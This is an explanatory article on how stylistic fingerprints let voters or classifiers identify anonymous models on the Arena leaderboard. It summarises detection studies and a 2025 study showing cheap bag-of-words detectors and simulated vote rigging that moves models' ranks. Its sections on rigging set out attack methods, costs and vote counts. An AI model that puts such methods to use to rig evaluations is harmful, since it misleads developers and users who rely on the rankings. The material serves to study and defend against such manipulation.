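# Stylistic Fingerprints and the Anonymity of Models in Blind Pairwise Voting

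## How anonymous pairwise voting ranks models

Arena is a public website where people compare anonymous AI models. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena uses millions of these choices to compute a score for each model and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. According to Arena's own history, the site began as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who turned it into a company in 2025. It was called LMArena by then, and Arena announced its current name on 28 January 2026. Arena is the best known of several such sites; *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also names Artificial Analysis and DesignArena.

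Anonymous pairwise voting depends on voters not knowing which model produced which answer. But models have habits of wording, length and layout, and image models have habits of colour and composition. A fingerprint is an unintended pattern of this kind that distinguishes one model's output from another's. De-anonymisation is using a fingerprint to work out which model produced an unnamed answer. If voters can do this, either themselves or with a program, the vote is no longer blind, and someone who wants to raise a particular model's ranking can tell when to vote for it.

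### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. It starts when a visitor submits a prompt in the site's battle mode. Arena draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the two answers without naming the models. The visitor can prefer one answer, call a tie, or move on without voting. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, follow-up questions go to the same two models until the visitor votes, and the site then draws a new pair. A voter can therefore read several answers from each model before deciding, which provides more text for recognising the models.

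The site shows the models' names as soon as the visitor has voted. Arena's *FAQ* says the names are hidden until then for fairness and to remove bias. A voter who saw a famous name above one answer might judge the name rather than the answer. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking. The site also has a side-by-side mode, in which the visitor chooses two models by name, and a direct mode for chatting with one model. LMArena excluded votes and chats in those modes from the leaderboards because the models in them are not anonymous.

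Even the revealed name can be an alias, because developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared there as "Nano-Banana".

A model can also reveal its identity by stating its name in an answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena discards votes where this happens. The rule doesn't cover stylistic clues. Arena makes these easier to learn by showing both models' names after each vote, which gives regular visitors labelled samples of each model's writing. Visitors can also read more labelled samples in the modes that display model names.

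Since March 2026, Arena has run an experiment that turns 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These battles begin mid-conversation, after the visitor has already been talking to a model. Arena began counting votes from them on 12 May.

### From votes to scores

A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, because the models have not all faced the same opponents. Arena turns the list into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets one number, R, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

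P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 10 and the 400 come from the Elo system for rating chess players and only set the scale. If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of their battles. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change them.

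The leaderboard for text on 22 November 2026, as published by Arena (2026), shows how small the gaps are near the top.

| Lead in points | Example from the text leaderboard | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) over Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 51% |
| 34 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 55% |
| 100 | none, for comparison | 64% |
| 222 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 78% |

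The models in fifth to tenth place were within six points of each other. With a six-point gap, the higher-scoring model would win fewer than 51 battles in 100. Arena publishes confidence intervals with the scores and marks statistical ties, but a reader who looks only at the rank can't tell how close the models are.

Arena fits all the scores jointly to all the votes, using a calculation that Min and colleagues write out. For any trial set of scores, each vote has a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability those scores gave to the actual result. Arena uses the scores with the lowest average penalty. With a 100-point gap, the penalty is about 0.45 when the favourite wins and 1.02 when the underdog wins (in natural logarithms), so upsets move the scores more than expected results do. A tie counts as one win for each side, and an abstention doesn't count.

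Joint fitting lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B in 64% of their battles, and B beats C in 64% of theirs, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. A vote on two models can therefore also change a third model's score.

Arena's scores are often called Elo scores because the site originally updated two models' ratings after each battle, as chess federations do after each game. Elo gives more weight to recent results. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry fit gives votes the same weight regardless of when they were cast, on the assumption that the models do not change. In 2025, however, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* a scheme that gives less weight to common kinds of battles, so that new models with few votes and retired models that can collect no more are fairly represented.

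The fit can also include features other than the identities of the two models. Arena uses this for style control, which estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. Style control adjusts the scores after the vote, so voters still see every heading, bullet point and emoji, and it does not help keep the models anonymous. Style normalisation, by contrast, changes the answers before voters see them so that they look alike.

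### Votes and interactions

Many people who submit a prompt never vote, so an interaction (any prompt submitted to the leaderboard) must be distinguished from a vote (a recorded preference or tie). In April 2025, Arena reported more than three million votes and tens of millions of pairings served, so most pairings had ended without a vote.

Studies of rigging count votes differently. Min and colleagues use "votes" for all the battles an attacker must go through. They note that a parallel study by Huang and colleagues calls these "interactions" and uses "votes" only for battles in which the model under attack seems to be present. As a result, a figure from one study can look a hundred times larger than a figure from the other even when the attacks take about the same effort.

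The factor of a hundred comes from the number of models on the site. If a site has K models and draws pairs evenly, each model belongs to K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so it appears in 2/K of all battles. With the 190 models that Min and colleagues assumed, that is about 1%. Fleisig and colleagues put the number on the live site at about 300 in 2026, which gives 0.67%, or one battle in 150. The leaderboard lists more than 300 models, but it keeps 2023 models such as LLaMA 13B and Dolly 2.0, and Arena withdraws old models from battles.

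Real sampling is less even than the formula assumes. In its leaderboard policy of April 2026, Arena describes the chance of drawing a publicly available model as typically uniform, with adjustments. It requires at least one public model in every battle, and two in at least 20% of battles, so unreleased models may take one of the two places in up to 80% of battles. If they filled all those places, a public model would appear in only 1.2/K of battles. The figure of 2/K is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for an ordinary public model, before any adjustment in its favour.

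### What a high rank is worth

The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 rested on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. The platform as a whole is much larger, since it also ranks models for images, video, web development, search and other uses. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, gave totals in June 2026 of more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month. (The conversations include chats with named models, so dividing the votes by them does not tell how often people vote in battles.)

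Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, a service for which Angelopoulos reported annualised revenue of $100 million. In October investors put $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Those sums measure the ranking's value to Arena. Its value to a developer depends on how other people use it. Fleisig and colleagues list effects on users' choice of model, publicity, funding decisions and, through these, revenue. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers and AI companies consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Neither source estimates the value of a single place, and Fleisig and colleagues present their list as a reason for studying manipulation, not as a finding. But first place clearly brings attention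 that second place does not. Arena's own page opens with the top model and its lead, which in November was seven points, equivalent to 51 wins in 100 against the second-place model.

### What a voter may do on recognising a model

Recognizing a model does not by itself bias a vote. A voter who thinks "this is Claude" may still judge the answer on its merits, and that vote is as good as a blind one. Liking the model's style is not bias either, because Arena measures what people prefer, and a warm tone or a tidy table is part of the answer. This makes bias hard to measure from outside, since the features that identify a model may also win it votes.

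Another voter favours a brand without meaning any harm. He pays for one company's assistant, thinks well of it, recognises its style and votes for it when the two answers seem about equally good. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this. Such voters do not fully cancel one another out, because a company with many admirers gains more from them than a newcomer with none.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the battles that Arena starts in the middle of direct chats. Arena found that models had an advantage in these battles if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns, and it added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for it. The advantage could come from brand loyalty, a preference for continuity, or an earlier conversation that better suits another model from the same organisation. The correction works the same way whatever the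 cause.

The remaining possibility is to rig the vote by voting to move a model's rank, regardless of which answer is better. The target model is the one whose rank the attacker wants to raise or lower. An attacker casting many votes would use a detector rather than their own eye for style. A detector is a classifier that judges whether an answer came from a given model, or which of several models it came from. Some detectors need only simple input, such as a bag-of-words, which records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order.

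The data record only which model won and which lost, so a vote from someone rigging the ranking looks the same as one from an admirer or an honest judge. The fit treats all three alike, and because scores are close, the ranking is sensitive to both rigging and favoritism. A model that wins exactly half its battles against opponents of equal strength would win 51% if 2% of the votes in its battles went to it automatically and the rest still split evenly. That would raise its score by seven points, as much as first place's lead over second in November.

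The average model on the text leaderboard has some 43,000 votes, so about 900 additional wins would raise its score by seven points if it were evenly matched with its opponents, ignoring Arena's reweighting. Newer models have fewer votes and would need fewer wins. But if the target appears in one battle in 150, an attacker would need roughly 130,000 battles to encounter it 900 times, even with a detector that never errs.

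In target-only voting, the attacker rigs only the battles where the target seems to be present. In the others, the attacker abstains, calls a tie or votes as an ordinary user would, so those battles are wasted. Min and colleagues proposed omnipresent voting to avoid this waste. The attacker rigs every battle, whether or not the target is present. This makes recognition harder, because the detector must identify both models in each battle instead of only deciding whether one of them is the target.

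Attackers can manipulate a ranking without recognizing which model wrote which answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe attackers who write all their prompts in a language that the model they want to promote handles unusually well, and vote for whichever answer is better. Each vote is honest, and hiding the models' identities more thoroughly would not stop these attackers.

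## Which habits of wording and format give a model away

A detector can work only if each model's answers differ consistently from the others'. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested for such differences among five chatbots current at the end of 2024: GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Given a single answer, their classifier correctly identified which of the five wrote it 97.1% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

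### The five-way test

Sun and colleagues sent all five chatbots the same prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues and instructions. They collected 11,000 answers from each chatbot, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The researchers built the classifier from LLM2vec, an existing program that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They added a layer that turns the embedding into a probability for each chatbot, then adjusted the program on the training answers until the true author usually had the highest probability. The classifier read at most the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer.

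BERT, a text model from 2018, reached 91.1% on the same five chatbots, so the high accuracy does not depend on LLM2vec. With only two candidates, where chance is 50%, LLM2vec scored between 97.2% (ChatGPT and DeepSeek) and 99.9% (Gemini and DeepSeek).

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so a detector for Arena would have to work on prompts unlike those in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this with a classifier that told apart four small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, where chance is 25%. After training on UltraChat, the classifier scored 96.3% on further UltraChat prompts, 92.4% on WildChat and 89.9% on LmsysChat. The last two are collections of real users' conversations. Accuracy was lower for closely related models. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, again against 25% by chance.

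### What remains when words or layout go

To find out which features the classifier needed, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What remained of each answer | Accuracy (five chatbots, chance 20%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
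| Layout only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |

The classifier lost only about six points when the words were shuffled, even though shuffling destroys sentences and arguments and leaves little more than a bag-of-words. Most of the fingerprint is therefore in which words a model uses and how often. Letter frequencies are much less useful for identifying a model, because they are almost the same across the chatbots.

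A much simpler classifier, which weighs the frequencies of single words and word pairs, still reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases it relied on to identify ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall". For Claude, they included "here", "according to" and "based on", and Claude's answers often opened by referring to the text that the user had supplied. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models did, a difference too small for a reader to notice. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

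The layouts also differed. ChatGPT tended to put a heading over its answer and to bold the key point of each numbered item. Claude used plain numbers and bullets, and many of its answers had no bold text or headings. Gemini used more italics than the others.

Plain formatting does not hide which model wrote an answer. When Sun and colleagues told the four small open models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy in identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and with a limit of one paragraph and 100 words it fell only to 93.0%. Answers remained easy to attribute even after another model had paraphrased them.

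### Newer models

Most of the chatbots in that test are now two years old. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight newer ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They collected answers to 799 prompts and trained a separate simple classifier on each kind of feature. Random guessing would name the right model 12.5% of the time. They then cut words from the beginning and end of each answer, removed its formatting, capitals, punctuation and emoji, and ran the test again.

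| Kind of feature | Full answer | Stripped answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length, structure, layout and punctuation | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Words, word pairs and short runs of characters | 80.1% | 67.8% |
| Embedding of the answer's meaning | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| All of these together | 81.4% | 67.0% |

Wording again matters more than layout. The best figure is well below 97.1%, but the test had more candidates, a simpler classifier and about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000, so the lower figure does not mean that newer models are harder to tell apart.

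Modarres and colleagues also took the topic out of the comparison by averaging the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracting that average from each one. This left only how each answer differed from the others, and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. The calculation requires an answer from every candidate model, but a battle provides only two answers.

The kind of request made a large difference. The researchers trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five tasks.

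| Task | Accuracy (eight models, chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining given sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.9% |

Modarres and colleagues suggest that tasks such as rewriting leave the model fewer choices, since the user has already supplied much of the content. A model's anonymity in a battle therefore depends partly on the prompt. A visitor who wants to rig a vote can choose that prompt, and some proposed attacks train a separate detector for each one.

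Fingerprints exist in other languages too, but a detector trained in one language works poorly in another. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese and Persian and collected new answers. Within each language, the results followed the English pattern. For tests across languages, they left out the word and character counts, which cannot carry over between scripts. Accuracy with the remaining combined features ranged from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese), compared with the same 12.5% baseline.

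### Political analysis in a fixed role

A model can sometimes be identified even when its assignment is narrow. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) studied models that all assessed political statements under the same instructions, which concealed the models' identities. He trained T5-base, a small language model, on 1,375 analyses of 55 statements and tested it on analyses of 24 new statements. It chose among five classes (four named models and an "unknown" class of texts by Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B), so chance is 20%.

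Dietrich reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts credited to a model that the model actually wrote, and recall is the share of the model's texts that the classifier correctly credited to it. An F1 of 1 means no errors of either kind.

| Author of the text | F1 on new statements |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Large | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.996 |
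| Unknown (Qwen or Llama) | 0.951 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.945 |

The average was 0.978. T5-base was trained on texts labeled "unknown", so its score for that class does not reliably show how it would classify text from an unfamiliar model.

These scores may be better than those on rewriting tasks because the two kinds of constraint differ. In a rewriting task, the user supplies the words. Dietrich's models had a fixed role but wrote their own analyses, and GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated". His classifier also had only one kind of text to learn.

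Dietrich also tested general chatbots as detectors. The only candidates were the four named models, so chance is 25%, though he compares the results with 20%, the level for five classes. With no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 24% on a smaller sample, no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 99.6%.

### One-word answers

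Even a one-word answer, which has almost no style, can help identify a model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models 96 everyday questions, such as to name a colour, a poet or a smell in one word. Most models give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual one, such as "petrichor" where others say "lavender", is likely to give it again.

Parikh recorded how often each model gave each answer, then looked for the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in five of six answers and another never did. The method adds 0.1 to each count so that one unexpected answer cannot rule out a model. A new "petrichor" then multiplies the odds of the first model over the second by 5.1/0.1, or 51. The method multiplies these ratios across all the questions.

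With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, against a chance level of 1.1%. Accuracy fell to 78.2% with twenty answers, 54.5% with ten and 28.1% with five. An ordinary battle ends after one or a few answers, so these results matter more for Parikh's intended use, checking which model a provider is actually serving. But they show that a fingerprint can remain even when length, layout and sentence structure are gone.

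### New versions and missing candidates

In each of these tests, the classifier had examples or records of the models it had to recognise, but developers keep releasing new models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Sun and colleagues' method on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Random guessing would pick the right family 20% of the time. The method identified the right family for 99.6% of new texts by the same versions, but for only 72.0% of texts by the three later versions of each family. When the subject matter changed as well, accuracy fell to 65.3%.

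Ko and colleagues' own method fits a separate language model to each family's texts and attributes a new text to the family whose language model predicts its words best, with a cap on how much any single token can count. It held up better, at 84.3% and 74.3%, but these scores are still far below 99.6%, so anyone who wants a reliable detector has to collect new answers when a model changes. This doesn't have to take many answers, since about 440 training texts were enough for an F1 of 0.977 in Dietrich's narrow task.

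In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current chatbots one story, news article or opinion piece at a time and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 developers. There is no exact chance level without a list, but a random pick would be right about 9% of the time among the 11 developers and 3% among the 34 models.

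Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 59.9% of the texts. It was right for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35.1% of the rest, some of which read like the work of Claude or GPT. GPT-6.1 Sol, also a strong chatbot, named the right developer only 22.6% of the time.

Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 10.7% of all texts, and for 64% of those by three models released before mid-2025. For models released in 2026, it was right for one of 1,792 texts. This seriously limits vote-rigging, because one developer often has several models near the top of a leaderboard. An attacker whose detector recognised only "Google" could not tell whether an answer came from Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Argon, the top two models in November.

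The chatbots also had to explain their choices, and Desai and colleagues pooled the explanations into a profile of each developer's style:

- **GPT:** hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms, and one-line paragraphs in stories.
- **Claude:** fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings, and spaces around dashes.
- **Gemini:** stacked adjectives, stock clichés, invented sources and quotations in news articles, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

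These cues come from longer prose rather than chat answers, and a chatbot's explanation may not reveal what led to its choice. Still, different chatbots described the three developers in largely the same way.

### Where fingerprints come from

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, mostly from the web. Further training on example conversations and scored answers turns it into an assistant. Each stage could leave a fingerprint, though the evidence is stronger for some stages than others.

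Models can be told apart after pretraining, before they are trained as assistants. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) began with six public models of about the same size that had not yet been trained as assistants. A classifier identified which model had written a text 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. The identifying fragments included heading marks, leftover page labels such as "Tags" and "Category", and rows of X's like those used to mask personal details. These probably reflect how each developer collected and cleaned its data.

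Public models differ in many ways besides their data, so Suzuki and colleagues also trained their own models on identical text. Accuracy in telling apart three models of different sizes was 55.6%, against 33.3% by chance. It was 46.1% for three models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Identical data removed much of the fingerprint but not all. The differences caused by the seed faded with longer training. This is good evidence that data matters and that chance plays a part, but the models had at most three billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest chatbots requires some extrapolation.

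Layout habits seem to come mostly from the later stages of training. Sun and colleagues' layout-only classifier scored 77.7% on the four small open models after they were trained as assistants, but 38.5% on the same models before that training. Random guessing would score 25%. The earlier versions mostly wrote plain text. Part of the gap may be due to the prompts, since the assistants answered chat requests while the earlier versions continued web pages.

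Sun and colleagues also trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Training on example conversations can therefore replace much of a model's earlier fingerprint, and one model may inherit another's style this way.

The best-documented habit to come from training on scored answers is the mention of goblins and gremlins in metaphors by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The score that rewarded this personality during training had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to answers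 without the personality, and later models learned from text that already contained it.

This is a company's account of its own product, but it links a recognisable word to a particular reward and follows the word through training. It does not show how much of a whole fingerprint such rewards explain. That remains unknown, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Suzuki and colleagues varied this stage of training on its own.

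House style, meaning the tone and layout that a developer chooses, can also come from instructions placed before the user's message. The Nerdy personality had such instructions, and Parikh found indirect signs of other such instructions in billing records. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens when sent to Grok 4.7 and as 12 when sent to GPT-4o. The difference suggests that Grok's prompt included a long hidden text, though Parikh could not read it or rule out that the intermediary service had added it.

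Such instructions explain only part of what gives a model away. When Parikh placed a generic instruction before the questions, identification accuracy among the 94 models fell by 6 to 9 points. With a made-up persona, it fell by 9 to 16 points. In both cases, accuracy was still above 90% with 31 questions asked four times each.

### What people can recognise unaided

Most experiments on human readers ask whether a text comes from an AI or a person. The results vary widely with the readers and the setting:

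- In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators were right 87.6% of the time over about 9,000 examples.
- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats were right 72.1% of the time.
- In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people who had worked in groups of three did no better than chance. They took AI teammates for humans 358 times and recognised them as AI 217 times.

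Guessing between two options would be right about half the time. These figures don't carry over to Arena, where voters already know that both answers come from machines and would have to tell which machines, perhaps from different cues. The AI participants in the Turing Hotel wrote much longer messages than people did, and such length can show that a writer is a machine without showing which one.

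A controlled test of the second ability would show people unlabeled answers and a list of models, then count how often they picked the right model without software. These three studies include no such count, so they provide no human figure to compare with the classifier's 97.1%.

The classifier results give some reason to think that regular voters could learn to recognise a few models, since voters can see opening words, headings and bold type. A voter with a favourite also has an easier task than the classifiers, because they need to recognise only that model. But much of the fingerprint consists of small differences in how often common words appear, which readers don't count, and a voter on Arena faces hundreds of possible models, while the classifiers had to distinguish only five.

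Asking voters in ordinary battles to guess the models just before the names appear would test recognition more directly than comparing blind votes with labelled ones. If two groups judged the same pairs of answers and only one group saw the models' names, the difference between their votes would measure how much the names sway people, but not whether the blind group had guessed them. Arena's side-by-side mode is a poor substitute for the two-group experiment because its visitors choose both the models and the prompts.

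People have often guessed publicly at who made a codenamed model, notably gpt2-chatbot in 2024, which turned out to be OpenAI's, and Nano-Banana in 2025, which was Google's. A correct guess is weak evidence that people can recognise a model's style, because the name "gpt2" already points to OpenAI, rumours circulate, and nobody counts the wrong guesses.

Using chatbots as detectors is a cleaner way to test whether style can reveal who made an unfamiliar model. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it did. It did not name the exact model for any text from the 24 models released in 2026. A codename may therefore hide which model is being tested while the writing still reveals its developer, at least to a strong chatbot.

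## The 2025 Chatbot Arena study: naming the model and moving its rank

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use fingerprints to change the ranking on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They built detectors for 22 models and simulated an attacker who voted for one model whenever a detector recognised it. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-ranked model into first place, and about 45,000 interactions to get that many chances to vote. The simulated site had no defences against the attack.

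In August 2024, four of the researchers told Arena's team that they could identify the site's anonymous models. Three members of that team, Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, then joined the study as co-authors, and Arena supplied the simulation software. Arena's involvement gives little reason to doubt the attack results, which are unfavourable to the site, but more reason to be careful with the paper's estimates of how well Arena's defences work. The study came out in January 2025 and appeared that July in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine learning conference. The abstract there has the same headline figures of more than 95% accuracy and roughly a thousand votes.

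### Asking the model for its name

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Huang and colleagues asked the models about their identity in five different wordings, with 1,000 queries for each, and recorded how often the answer identified the model. The table compares the results for a direct question about the model's name and a vaguer one about its role as an AI.

| Model | Asked for its name | Asked about its role |
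|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 98.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |

More than half of the models identified themselves over 90% of the time when asked for their name. Small changes in wording could greatly change this rate. Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 98.2% to 54.5% between two questions that most people would take to mean the same thing. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not identify itself under any of the five wordings.

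Some newer models identify their own family more consistently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a test of o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason before they answer. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. A larger collection, ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, has 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models identified themselves correctly in 84.5% of the answers and named another company in 8.2%. The company they most often named by mistake was OpenAI, so an answer that names OpenAI is generally weaker evidence of who made the model than one that names a company that models rarely claim by mistake.

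An attacker who asks a model for its name may well learn it, but this does not help much, because Arena discards the vote that follows. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which Arena's founders described the site, explains that they search each conversation for the names of models and companies and remove any conversation that contains one. This rule would also remove the vote of a visitor who asked for a short history of OpenAI.

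In July 2025 Arena strengthened this filter. In addition to the check for certain words, a language model now labels conversations in which the user tries to extract a model's identity, and Arena removes them. Neither version of the filter catches answers that reveal which model wrote them only through style, and Huang and colleagues built their main detector for such answers.

### One detector for each prompt

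The attacker in the study chooses a prompt in advance, collects answers to it from many models, and trains a classifier to tell whether the target model wrote a given answer to that prompt. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every combination of prompt and target, using 50 answers from the target and 50 from other models. They did this for all 22 models on 200 prompts of eight types, including ordinary English chat, maths, code and requests in other languages.

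The study used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Applied to a bag-of-words, it gives each word a weight, multiplies that weight by the number of times the word occurs in the answer, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the target model wrote the answer. If the word "overall" has a weight of 0.8 for some target, an answer that uses it twice gets 1.6 added to its total, which multiplies the odds that the target wrote it by e^1.6, or about 5. Words that the target avoids have negative weights and lower the odds.

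On English prompts, the bag-of-words detectors were right 92.0 to 95.8% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Length alone gave accuracies of about 63 to 78%. The bag-of-words detectors did even better on maths, code and prompts in other languages.

A detector that reads answers to only one prompt has a much easier task than Sun and colleagues' classifier, which reached a similar accuracy of 97.1% while choosing among five models and handling new prompts. When prompts vary, most of the differences between two answers come from their subjects, and the classifier needs thousands of examples to learn which differences come from the model. With a single prompt, the subject stays the same and nearly all the remaining variation is due to either the model's habits or chance, which fifty answers are enough to tell apart.

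One of the study's maths prompts gives the combined perimeter of three equal squares, 36 cm, and asks for the area and perimeter of a rectangle made from them. Every competent model finds that the rectangle measures 9 cm by 3 cm, so the numbers don't distinguish the models. But one model may restate the problem first, another may number its steps, and a third may write "Therefore" before each result, and each will probably do much the same when it gets the prompt again. These habits may be why the detectors did so well on maths, even though the problems have a single right answer.

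The averaging that Modarres and colleagues used also removes the subject, but it requires an answer from every candidate. An attacker who fixes the prompt needs only the two answers from the battle and the training answers collected beforehand.

High average accuracy doesn't prove that a detector can distinguish between closely related models. This matters at the top of a leaderboard, where such models often rank near each other. The 22 models included seven from OpenAI, two of them versions of GPT-4o released three months apart. If the "other" answers came evenly from the other 21 models, each supplied less than 5% of them and less than 2.5% of the whole test. A detector for the August version of GPT-4o could then mistake every answer by the May version for its target and still score above 97%. The site also had more than a hundred models that were not among the 22.

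### What the detectors cost

Huang and colleagues estimate that this costs at most $440. Nearly all of that goes to collecting answers, since a logistic regression trains in moments on an ordinary computer. They limited each answer to 512 tokens and used the highest prices among the models they tested, which were $5.00 per million output tokens for proprietary models and $1.80 for open ones. Fifty answers to one prompt cost 12.8 cents from a proprietary model and 4.6 cents from an open one. For ten proprietary and twenty open models, the total is $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

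The same answers can be used to build a detector for every target, because each model's answers serve as the "others" in another model's detector. An attacker could therefore switch to promoting a different model without buying more answers. The $440 covers only 30 models, however. Covering all 129 models on the simulated leaderboard, with the same mix of prices, would cost about $1,900. That is still very little compared with what a company might hope to gain from a higher rank, so the cost of the detectors would not have deterred anyone.

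### Adding votes to the real record

To find out how many votes an attacker would need, Huang and colleagues simulated attacks on an offline copy of the leaderboard, using 1,670,250 real Arena votes cast by 477,322 users. In each interaction, the simulated attacker saw a random pair of models. If the detector recognised the target, the attacker voted for it, or against it if the aim was to lower its rank. Otherwise the attacker did not vote. The researchers then refitted the scores with the new votes and checked the target's new rank.

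| Model | Change of rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-ranked model | 2 to 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129 to 128 | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129 to 125 | 381 | 24,000 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 125 to 129 | 574 | 40,000 |

The interactions outnumber the votes by roughly 65 to 1 in most rows, because each model appears in only about one battle in 65. The "roughly a thousand votes" in the abstract therefore counts the battles the attacker has to rig, not the total interactions required.

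The effort needed to move a model by one place varied a good deal because places are not evenly spaced. According to the paper's text, such a move takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its table has two exceptions, at 1,236 and 3,125 votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 18,000 interactions to rise from fifth to fourth, another 126,000 (more than half the total) to reach third, another 40,000 to reach second, and another 22,000 to reach first.

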